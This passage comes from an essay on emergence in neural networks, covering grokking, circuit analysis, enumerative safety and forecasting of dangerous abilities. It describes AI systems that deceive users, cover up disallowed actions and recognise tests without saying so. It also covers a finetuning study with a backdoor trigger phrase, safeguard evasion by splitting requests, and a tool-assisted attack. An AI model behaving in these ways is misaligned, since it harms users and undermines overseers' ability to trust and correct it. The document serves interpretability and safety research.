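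Lin and Wang got an earlier signal by disturbing the training. They changed the weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalised. Early in the plateau, the size of the change had no consistent effect. From about 4,000 epochs before accuracy reached 90%, stronger weight decay brought generalisation forward and weaker weight decay delayed it. This is good evidence of a hidden change, but it can't be used to forecast the jump, because they had to train every disturbed copy until it generalised. They also used only runs with a long plateau and a clear jump, which made up 105 of the 1,000 they screened.

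Other researchers want measures that don't depend on one task's algorithm. In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that existing measures track grokking without explaining why it happens. They propose the average distance between the embeddings of neighbouring numbers, which is easy to compute but changes almost in step with test loss, so it gives little warning. According to *ILDR* (2026), the overall size of the weights usually shifts only at or after the jump. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes a more promising signal, a sharp increase in the curvature of the loss surface that began 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation. Researchers can measure this curvature without reverse-engineering the circuit, but it doesn't identify which mechanism is forming.

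The best forecasts so far rely on a known mechanism. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. The models learned to continue repeated sequences at different times, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe used the appearance of a previous-token head, the first half of the induction circuit, as a warning sign. It came a median of 975 steps before the ability. Howe used 15 of the runs to calibrate a 300-step window for when the ability would appear, and it appeared within that window in all 15 other runs. The same rule, fixed in advance, then worked for 10 out of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 out of 10 runs in a different artificial language.

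Howe built a language in which a previous-token head is useful for another reason and prevented ten networks from learning induction, but the alarm still went off in all ten. The false alarms disappeared when Howe also required an early sign in the network's behaviour. A different signal, which needed no knowledge of the mechanism, had looked impressive on grokking networks but failed when Howe tested it on new runs. So researchers can study a mechanism in one network and use what they learn to forecast its appearance in another, but this doesn't help with an ability whose mechanism nobody has found.

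### The same curve with a different mechanism

A late jump can also suggest the wrong mechanism. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, trained transformers on 40,000 artificial facts and on two-step questions of the form "When was Barack's wife born?" For 5% of the facts, the training data contained no two-step question that used them. They decoded the activations in the middle layers to see whether the network had identified the person who links the two steps, Michelle in this example.

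The networks fitted their training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 they began to identify the linking person in questions about the held-out facts, but they did not consistently use that information to find the answer until after a million steps. When the researchers added training questions that used the held-out facts in both steps, the same circuit was working within 300,000 steps. When the added questions used those facts only in the second step, accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but the right answers did not depend on first identifying the linking person. These networks also failed to combine new facts with old ones after further training.

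The networks without the expected circuit must have found their answers in some other way, so their jumps still had a mechanism. But the result shows that two networks with similar curves can have learned different things. All of these transformers reused the same layers several times, so ordinary transformers may behave differently.

### Four combinations

Jumps and new mechanisms can occur together or apart.

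| Case | Example | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| A jump with a new mechanism | Induction heads in small language models | The heads formed as in-context learning rose sharply |
| A jump without a new mechanism | Vision networks of increasing size, scored with a fixed error cutoff | Average error fell smoothly, and the cutoff created the jump |
| A new mechanism without a simultaneous jump | Addition modulo 113, epochs 1,400 to 9,400 | The circuit grew while performance on new pairs stayed poor |
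| Neither | Addition modulo 23, last stage of training | Weight decay slowly refined an existing mechanism |

The vision networks are the least certain case. The larger networks may contain circuits that the smaller ones lack, but the jump is not evidence that they do.

Those networks have the kind of curve that people cite as evidence of emergence with scale, but such a curve can occur without compositional emergence. The addition circuit is an example of compositional emergence without a change in scale, since its parts together do what none of them does alone, and they formed the circuit in a network of fixed size. Induction heads also separate the two kinds of emergence, because in-context learning jumped during training but ended at about the same level in small and large models.

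Grokking may be a poor guide to how often each case occurs in large language models. The addition network saw the same few thousand examples thousands of times, and Barez and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings carry over to large-scale pretraining. But they cite a similar order of events in work on factual knowledge, where attention circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau and performance then improved rapidly.

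### Placing an unexplained jump

The first step is to check whether the jump still appears with a continuous metric and across repeated runs. If it doesn't, no new mechanism is needed to explain it, though one may still have formed, as the addition circuit did while test loss was flat.

If the jump survives, researchers need to find the parts that produce the behaviour afterwards, then test whether the same computation already worked before the jump, with the rest of the network's influence removed. If it did, the jump came from something else, such as the loss of a competing mechanism. If it didn't, the mechanism may have formed at the jump, and researchers can check by changing when it can form. Olsson and colleagues did this with smeared keys, and the rise in in-context learning moved too. Similarly, *From Approximation to Emergence* counts a jump as a phase transition only if some measured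 quantity tracks the internal mechanism as well as the final accuracy.

These tests are easier within one training run than across model sizes. Neighbouring checkpoints have the same heads and neurons, but the parts of two separately trained models don't match up, so researchers must search the smaller model for the same computation. Failing to find it is weak evidence that it is missing. Researchers also need more than one model of each size. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that different seeds can lead to different internal mechanisms, yet most studies of circuits cover a single model, often at a single checkpoint.

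Madaan and colleagues saw a jump in MMLU scores that remained under a continuous metric. It seems to have come largely from learning to use the question format. It is still unclear whether the parts that match an answer to its letter formed at that point, or existed earlier while other influences on the choice outweighed them. To find out, researchers would have to locate those parts after the jump and test them in checkpoints from before it, preferably in several runs.

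## What emergence implies for understanding a network through its parts

Most research on circuits starts from a known behaviour, such as addition or copying, and looks for the parts that produce it. Some researchers hope to work in the other direction and understand a network's parts well enough to rule out dangerous behaviour that nobody has yet seen. Compositional emergence could make this harder, because a behaviour that comes from interacting parts may not be visible in any single part.

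### Listing every feature

People would like to know that a model will never lie to them or manipulate them. Such a claim has the form

for every input x, the model does not deliberately deceive anyone in response to x.

Ordinary testing covers only a sample of inputs, so it can't establish how a network behaves on every input. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, suggests a possible way around this problem. A complete set of a network's features would "in some sense" cover all its behaviour, including its behaviour on inputs unlike any in the tests. Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative.

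The approach became known as enumerative safety. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes it as listing all of a model's features and inspecting those related to dangerous capabilities or intentions. It credits the idea to Elhage and colleagues in 2022 and to Olah and Jermyn in 2023. According to *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), the reasoning is that a model is safe if all its features are safe and desirable for the task, and unsafe if any feature is harmful or does something unknown.

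Making the list is difficult because many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe each pattern of activity as a combination of a few features from a long list.

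*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, identified features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models. Some were for unsafe code, bias, sycophancy, deception and power seeking, and these influenced the model's outputs in the expected ways. But the researchers warn that the mere existence of such features shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. A model that can recognise a scam email, for example, probably needs a feature for deception. They think a satisfactory analysis would probably have to cover the circuits these features belong to.

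### Harmless features and a harmful connection

A list of features can also look harmless when the model is not. Imagine a sales assistant with two features. One, c, is 1 when the customer seems confused and 0 otherwise. The other, p, is 1 when the customer is about to pay and 0 otherwise. An honest assistant could use both, to explain things more slowly and to confirm the order. Suppose this one adds travel insurance that the customer did not ask for whenever

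wc + p − 1.5 > 0,

where w is the strength of the connection from c. The table gives the value of the left-hand side in two networks that differ only in w.

| Customer | w = 1 | w = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither confused nor about to pay | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Confused only | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| About to pay only | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Confused and about to pay | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The network with w = 1 charges confused customers for insurance just as they pay, while the one with w = −1 never does. Both networks have the same features, so even a complete and correct list of features would not distinguish them. Finding a feature for adding insurance would not reveal the problem either, because some customers ask for insurance. CeSIA's *Critiques of Interpretability*, part of an AI safety textbook, makes the same general objection that risk often comes from high-level behaviours, which people can miss if they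 inspect isolated components.

Adding "confused customer about to pay" to the list as its own feature would not fix the approach, because that feature is also harmless. A careful assistant could use it to pause the sale. There are also a great many combinations to consider, since just 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs and 170 billion groups of three.

Researchers can use the network's weights to narrow down which of these combinations to check, because a combination matters only if the weights let it affect something. This requires studying circuits as well as listing features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives a reason to study circuits, reporting that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it can be used to steer the model.

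The objection therefore shows that we can't infer that a model is safe just because its features are safe. It is weaker against Olah's proposal, which treats a complete list of features as a starting point for claims about behaviour. Those claims would also need an account of how the features connect.

None of this depends on scale. The two sales assistants are the same size, and the harm comes from the weights of one finished model. If the developers trained the assistant in ten sizes, unrequested charges might rise smoothly with size or appear suddenly, but a list of features would be equally uninformative in both cases. Conversely, a dangerous ability might appear suddenly in a larger model because of one new feature, and a list of that model's features could then reveal it. Jumps with scale make it hard to forecast a larger model's behaviour from smaller models, while interactions make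 it hard to judge a single model one part at a time.

### Two arguments that switch meanings

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue against trying to understand AI models by analysing their parts. They compare the models to the weather and the brain, which have huge numbers of components with weak nonlinear connections between them. Such systems, they write, have emergent properties that "spontaneously appear at a certain level of complexity" and that a smaller number of identical components would not have.

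Stanford HAI's 2023 article about Schaeffer and colleagues' work on metrics claims the opposite. According to its subheading, Stanford researchers have found that large language models "are not greater than the sum of their parts". Schaeffer was more cautious and, as quoted earlier, said only that there was no evidence of a greater whole.

Both arguments move from one meaning of emergence to another.

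| | Hendrycks and Hiscott | Stanford HAI's subheading |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Complex systems, including AI models, have properties that fewer components would lack | Apparent jumps with scale disappear under other metrics |
| Conclusion | Trying to explain models through their neurons and circuits is misguided | Language models are not greater than the sum of their parts |
| Missing step | If a property needs many components, people cannot explain it through those components and their connections | If scores improve smoothly from one model to the next, the parts inside each model contribute separately |

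Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument relies on an unstated assumption that if a behaviour needs several parts working together, it cannot be explained through those parts. This is false as a general rule. The network that adds modulo 113 and the induction circuit both need several parts working together, yet researchers have explained both through their parts and the connections between them. The word "identical" is also misleading, since training sets each parameter individually.

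Hendrycks and Hiscott mostly write that a full explanation is "likely intractable", which is more reasonable than calling it impossible. On this reading, a large model has too many interactions, each too weak, for people to follow. That may be true, but researchers would have to establish it by measuring how many interactions matter in large models, because the presence of emergent properties doesn't show this.

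Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers. They infer that we learn more from how the components are organised than from any component in isolation. The result does show that studying one component at a time can mislead, but it may simply reflect redundancy. Singh and colleagues also found redundancy among induction heads and still explained the circuit.

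Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws the opposite practical conclusion from emergent behaviour. In the April 2025 essay that prompted Hendrycks and Hiscott's reply, he argues that people struggle to predict and rule out dangerous behaviours because they don't understand the mechanisms inside models. He cites unexpected emergent behaviours as an example of this problem, and so as a reason to look inside models. Amodei disagrees with Hendrycks and Hiscott about whether doing so at the level of neurons and circuits is feasible, and calling a behaviour emergent can't settle that disagreement.

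The step missing from the HAI subheading also fails, because scores can improve smoothly across models that each depend on interacting parts. Olsson and colleagues had already published evidence of such parts when the article appeared, in their 2022 work on induction heads. So even Schaeffer's cautious wording is too strong if "parts" means the parts of a network. He may have meant only that larger models don't suddenly gain new abilities. If so, the phrase expresses that poorly.

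### Size, edge cases and the field's record

Hendrycks and Hiscott have better arguments that don't depend on emergence. One is that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, which is at least a billion times smaller. They add that if such a short explanation were possible, developers could probably have built a much simpler model.

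The addition network has a short explanation, but a language model that has to store facts about millions of people and places is unlikely to have one. However, an explanation of one behaviour needn't include all those facts, and people can use a large explanation without holding all of it in mind. Olah compares features to the entries in a database, which people can understand despite its size because it has a structure. In some language models, many neurons fit the pattern "token X in language Y". These are good reasons to think people can explain particular behaviours. They give less support to a guarantee that a model will never do something, because the guarantee has to cover the whole model.

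Their point about edge cases is more damaging. A short explanation leaves out unusual cases, which are often the risky ones. If an explanation correctly predicts a model's behaviour on 99.9% of a billion requests, it is wrong about a million of them, and people who want to misuse the model will look for those.

Hendrycks and Hiscott give two examples of explanations that failed in this way. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying components of Chinchilla that were involved in one task. A slight change to the task's format made those components less effective, so other parts of the model must also have been involved.

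As an alternative, they recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons. They report using it to make models more honest, more resistant to attacks and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects. But descriptions at this level also leave out detail, so they can miss edge cases.

In Olah's experience, searching from the top down makes it easy to find false support for an idea. For example, someone might expect an image model to contain a detector for dogs' heads. A probe could seem to find one in a layer that has only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog's head very accurately. Olah also expects a detailed theory to help with exceptions. The ideal gas law, for example, fails when a gas condenses into a liquid, and a theory of molecules can explain when that will happen.

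Finally, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the field has achieved little in more than a decade. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to a model, hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results, including doing worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The failure of saliency maps is weak evidence about circuits, since the method examines parts of the input rather than parts of the network. The results for sparse autoencoders are more relevant, because enumerative safety needs a reliable list of features.

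### Evidence since 2025

Later work has improved this record, though not always by analysing parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn its activations into text and another to reconstruct the activations from that text. In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test by researchers but its output didn't mention this.

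Other methods supported these findings, so they are good evidence that looking inside models can help with safety. But the method describes a whole pattern of activity at once, without dividing it into parts or tracing their connections, so it is closer to the higher-level approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. Its training also rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful explanations, which is one reason the researchers checked their findings in other ways.

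The case for analysing parts has also become stronger. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for why neurons looked so confusing. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Roughly 90% of the neuron roles examined had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. In a 2023 project at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by even the most generous measure.

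Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as "one job" and on how much weak activity the researchers include. If they hold up, listing a network's parts will be much easier than many researchers expected. That would not answer the compositional objection, because both features of the imaginary sales assistant were clear and the harm came from the connection between them.

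The companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, goes further by examining what neurons do within small circuits. It divides each neuron's activity into "modes", or computational roles. One neuron that responds to Colorado, for example, has a rare mode for tornadoes. A description based only on typical examples would miss this mode, the kind of edge case that Hendrycks and Hiscott have in mind.

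### Tracing interactions with attribution graphs

According to Barez and colleagues, the best-known circuits in language models include induction heads and a circuit that picks out the right person in a sentence about two people. Most known circuits come from small models or narrow tasks. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, extend circuit analysis to large language models.

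1. They train a substitute for some of the model's layers that produces similar outputs with features that are easier to interpret.
2. They run a single prompt and record which features become active.
3. They estimate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and keep only the strongest connections.
4. They change some of the features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

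If a prompt asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a graph might show features for the tower activating features for France, which then help to produce "Paris". A list of features would leave out this connection. But each graph covers only one prompt, and on a different prompt the network may activate different features or use the same ones differently.

The method has worked in several models, but according to a research roundup, *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights, July '25*, it can explain only a minority of prompts. It can therefore trace interactions in large models, but it is far from explaining all their behaviour.

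The graphs can also become very large. If 1,000 features are active on a prompt, almost 500,000 pairs of them might be connected. Keeping only the strongest connections makes a graph readable, but many weak connections can matter together. For example, 10,000 connections that each contribute 0.01% of the final score could add up to all of it. But if half raise the score and half lower it by the same amount, they cancel out and researchers can safely ignore them.

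Some evidence suggests that weak activity often matters little. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) highlights a result from the Goodfire work. In models that use only some of their units for each token, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by just 2.9%. This counts against the view that a model's behaviour depends on countless weak influences. But the 2.9% is an average over many tokens, so the weak activations could still be essential in rare cases. testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on models whose designs are secret.

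### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic was the best-known supporter of the effort to explain models completely. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction over the previous year. The team's main long-term aim had been to divide networks into interpretable components and describe how these interact. It now focuses on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at different levels of abstraction.

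Jack Lindsey says investigators need to know what models were "thinking" because Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. He adds that reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but have had more success translating its internal activity into text. Lindsey's team already uses such tools to monitor models, though he doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

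Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Some researchers still defend the older goal. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers are finding simpler circuits that more faithfully reproduce what models do, and that understanding mechanisms makes it much easier to work out what a model is doing.

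These decisions support Hendrycks and Hiscott's practical advice not to rely on a complete mechanistic explanation. They give weaker support to the claim that emergence makes such an explanation unattainable, because Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgent needs. A team could reasonably set aside a project that it expected to succeed only after many years.

### Predicting behaviour from parts and connections

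Explaining a behaviour after seeing it is easier than predicting it. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum essay, compares AI models to ecosystems, whose changes people can often explain in hindsight but can't predict. It suggests that advanced AI systems may be computationally irreducible, meaning the only way to find out exactly what they will do is to run them. If so, even a correct account of every circuit might not let researchers predict exactly what a system will do without running it.

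One reader replied that people may not need exact predictions. Someone who understood roughly how the chess program AlphaZero searches for good moves could predict that it would win, even though nobody can predict its every move without running it. Similarly, researchers might discover that a model checks whether it is still in training and behaves differently if it isn't. That would be an important warning even if they couldn't predict the model's exact words.

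A fair test of analysis by parts would check whether it predicts important behaviour on new inputs. Researchers would choose a behaviour, describe the parts and connections that produce it, and publish the description before testing. The new inputs should include unusual formats and combinations of features that didn't occur together in the original examples. Other teams would predict the same behaviour from the model's past behaviour, from higher-level patterns of activity, or from a list of features without their connections.

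In the sales example, someone who had never seen a confused customer pay could still predict the unwanted charge from the features, the threshold and the value of w, but not from the list of features alone. If descriptions of real circuits predicted cases like this better than the other methods did, that would show that researchers can trace at least some dangerous interactions. If they did worse, the descriptions might still be correct for the original examples, but they would be of little use for safety.

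Researchers could learn more from a failed prediction by measuring which parts were actually active and recalculating the result. If the new prediction is correct, they described the connections well but misjudged when the parts would be active. If it is still wrong, the description is missing some parts or connections. Tigges and colleagues have begun by testing whether their descriptions predict when individual neurons fire, which is easier than predicting what the whole model does.

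Even a perfect result would not prove that a model never does something. If 3,000 predictions on randomly chosen inputs were all correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. A claim about every input needs a proof based on the network's structure. Such a proof exists for the harmless sales assistant, with w = −1. Its score never rises above −0.5, whatever the customer does, so it never adds unrequested insurance. A similar proof for a language model would have to bound the combined effect of every connection, including the weak ones that an attribution graph leaves out.

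## What arguments about dangerous abilities need from emergence

Nobody can yet prove by examining a language model's parts that it will never do something dangerous. Developers therefore try to predict what a new model will be able to do, and test it once it is trained. The argument that emergence undermines these precautions goes back at least to a February 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues, a few months before Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities.

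### Dangerous abilities without warning

Their argument has roughly four steps.

1. Developers can forecast a larger model's average loss, so they know roughly what they will get for their money, which encourages them to build it.
2. This forecast doesn't tell them how well the model will do any particular task.
3. Some tasks are harmful.
4. Developers may therefore build a model with a harmful ability that they have not prepared for.

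The second step rests partly on the arithmetic and exam results described earlier. Ganguli and colleagues add an example from programming. When one of Google's models grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of its programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13%, after rising very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

The argument requires that people cannot predict the outcome they care about, such as whether a model can help someone attack a computer network. It doesn't require a jump in loss, since its first step is that loss falls smoothly. It also doesn't depend on how the ability arises inside the model.

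Even a jump in the ability itself is neither necessary nor sufficient for surprise. Water starts to boil abruptly, but this surprises nobody who knows its boiling point. A gradual improvement can surprise developers if no one measures it, or if it happens entirely between one model and the next. If each new model uses ten times as much computation as the last, developers could miss a smooth rise within that tenfold range.

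Ganguli and colleagues tested an ability that people had little reason to measure. They asked language models to predict whether defendants in a Florida county would reoffend, a task they think nobody should give a language model. Accuracy rose with size, reaching 63% for a model with 52 billion parameters, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an existing algorithm for scoring defendants' risk. When the prompt mentioned race, the largest model's rate of wrongly predicting reoffending was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

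This bias grew smoothly with model size, as did the toxicity of the models' text in a separate test. The reoffending example is therefore a better reason to test models on a wider range of tasks than to expect sudden jumps.

Testing after training can still give a warning before release, if the right test exists. CSET notes that it took almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and run trials of whether such models help people plan biological attacks. In one experiment, groups with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours on their plans. The models of the time did not seem to help, but if they had, the result would have come too late to give a warning before release.

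### The claim that emergent abilities were "debunked"

The work on metrics also does not prove that dangerous abilities will not arrive unexpectedly. CSET quotes the US House Science Committee as writing that earlier research had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". According to CSET, the earlier research was the paper by Wei and colleagues, and the analysis was the "mirage" paper, which attributed the jumps to the choice of metric.

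To dismiss the safety concern, the committee would have needed evidence that people could forecast the outcomes that matter before training the larger models. The word "debunked" goes well beyond what the experiments tested, as does Stanford HAI's claim about the sum of a model's parts.

Exaggeration on the other side may have made the word more tempting. CSET cites a *60 Minutes* voiceover saying that some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills" that nobody expected. No scientific definition of emergence included that claim, so rejecting it doesn't make abilities easier to predict.

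### Why a metric found afterwards is not a forecast

To forecast an ability, researchers have to know which task to measure, find a metric that improves smoothly across small models, and work out how that metric relates to success on the task. The last step is especially hard when every existing model fails the task.

Suppose three successive models score 10, 20 and 30 on a smooth metric, and none of them can do a dangerous task. The next model will probably score about 40, but the results so far are equally consistent with the ability appearing at a score of 35 or at 80. If the next model can do the task, researchers can rule out 80 and draw a curve that makes the ability look predictable, though they could not have drawn that curve with confidence beforehand.

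van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give a real example of how poorly failures constrain a forecast. They fitted a standard curve to the two smallest models in the Qwen2.5 family, which scored near zero on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The curve predicted almost 100% for the model with 32 billion parameters, which actually scored 12%.

Even finding a smooth metric may be difficult for real dangers. CSET asks whether any easily measured quantity could predict the scale at which a model would significantly help with a biological attack, and concludes that developing such a measure would not be straightforward.

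### How far ahead forecasts now work

Expert judgement has a mixed record. Jacob Steinhardt, whose blog post brought Anderson's essay into the AI debate, has run forecasting competitions for real money. According to CSET, forecasts made in 2021 greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022, but the next year's forecasts were much more accurate.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for a method that works when all the available models are still at chance. They found that finetuning, or further training on examples of the task, makes an ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples shift it further. They describe a model's score as

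score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's loss, B is the score before the ability appears, A is how steeply the score then rises, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. They fitted a curve for how E changes with the number of finetuning examples, then extended it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

Using only versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, researchers correctly forecast when an ability would appear in models with 7 and 13 billion. The method could predict results for models trained with about four times as much computation on MMLU and GSM8K, but only about twice as much on tests of common sense and grammar.

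Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if it was within 0.1 of the true loss threshold, but a difference that small can correspond to a large difference in model size. For the LLaMA 2 family, they predicted that success on a set of hard programming problems would begin at a loss only 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. There was no such model to test the prediction on.

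van Adrichem and colleagues have since forecast much further ahead by giving weak models hints. They show a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model that has seen the solution influence each token it writes. With enough help, even models that normally score near zero get some answers right. Accuracy rises smoothly with both the amount of help H and the logarithm of model scale C, so the researchers fit one formula to both:

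accuracy = max(F, b + (a − b) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the other symbols are constants that the researchers fit to the data. F, b and a set the floor and ceiling, while β₁ and β₂ determine how much extra help has the same effect as a given increase in scale. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a larger model without hints.

They fitted the formula to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs and forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as much computation. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%, while a standard curve's forecast was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

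These results are impressive, though the larger models already existed and the researchers left them out when fitting the formula. Repeating the training runs with different seeds also reduced the error. In the experiments with a stronger model's help, the average error was 3.3 points with several seeds at most sizes, but 10.2 with only the original run at each size. This fits the evidence, which Baherwani and colleagues also discuss, that the seed can determine whether a model of a given size learns a task.

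Other recent methods do well on average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts accuracy from a model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. An error of 66 points on one task and 1 point on each of the others would give almost the same average, so a low average can hide a serious failure. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple power law relates computation directly to the logarithm of accuracy if the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed.

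Some failed forecasts may be due to badly trained small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters under different settings, such as the learning rate. They could not reliably fit a scaling law for loss with 16 combinations of settings per model size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Small errors still build up when researchers extrapolate far, and even a good forecast of loss is not enough to predict multiple-choice scores, which also depend on how much probability a model gives to the wrong options, a problem Schaeffer and colleagues identified in 2024.

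Warnings can also come during a training run. In Howe's small models, changing the learning rate or batch size changed the delay between the warning sign in the induction circuit and the ability, but the sign typically appeared after about 84% of the training steps needed for the ability. If the sign appeared at step 5,000, the ability would be expected at around step 5,900. For an ability with a known mechanism, monitoring for such a sign could let a developer pause a run before the ability appears.

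None of these studies forecasts a dangerous ability. The hint method requires a worked solution to every problem, and van Adrichem and colleagues have not tried it on safety tests. They suggest that a hint for a longer task could replay part of a successful attempt and let the model finish it. Measuring a rare success also takes many attempts, and they estimate that a single attempt at one UK government test of hacking ability costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model.

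### What official reports and company policies assume

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will appear, and they disagree about how unpredictable the capabilities are. The report covers evidence published before December 2025, so it does not include the results with hints. It also warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict a model's real-world usefulness or risk. Even a perfect forecast of a benchmark score would therefore leave both uncertain.

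Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Several include "if-then commitments", in which a company decides in advance which safeguards to add if a model reaches a certain level of capability. These commitments depend on tests that detect the ability in time, but not on forecasts of when it will appear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that failing to find a risk doesn't show that the risk is low.

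Developers can also act before they have a clear answer. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Independent reviewers may catch dangers that a company's own tests miss. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July covers risk reports and their external review.

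### New abilities from an unchanged model

A model can also become more dangerous without getting larger. People can write better prompts, connect it to tools or combine it with other software. They can also finetune it, which changes its parameters but not its size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent improvements have increasingly come from training after the main run and from extra computation when the model is used. A forecast based only on model size would miss these gains.

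Suppose an attack has three steps, and a model succeeds at each step 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the attack in about 3% of attempts. Then someone adds a tool that checks each step and lets the model try up to five times. If the attempts are also independent, the chance of completing a step rises to 83%, and that of completing the attack to about 58%. The model is unchanged and would get the same score on a test of each step.

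This resembles compositional emergence, but here the interacting parts are the model and its tools, not parts inside a network as in the earlier examples. The model rarely succeeds without the tool, which does nothing on its own. To detect the danger, testers would have to attempt the whole task with the tools an attacker might use.

Dangerous skills do not always combine, though. As the work on two-step questions showed, models often fail to connect steps they can do separately. If a model has several dangerous skills, that is a reason to test them in combination, but only weak evidence that a particular combination will work.

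The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that users can also sometimes get around safeguards and obtain harmful outputs by breaking a request into smaller steps, each of which may look harmless. The report describes system safety analysis, which looks for hazards arising from interactions between a system's components, its users and its surroundings. This method suits the problem better than testing the model alone, but testers still can't try every tool and prompt that people might invent later.

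### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Betley, Tan and colleagues, uses "emergent" in yet another sense. They finetuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, the finetuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. On a broader set of questions, the finetuned model's rate was about 6%.

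The effect spread surprisingly far from such narrow training. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, finetuning on similar code produced almost no misaligned answers, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. Its answers to other questions were misaligned about half the time with the phrase and almost never without it, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem.

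This is not emergence with scale, because the model was the same size before and after finetuning. Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, so it does not require a very large model.

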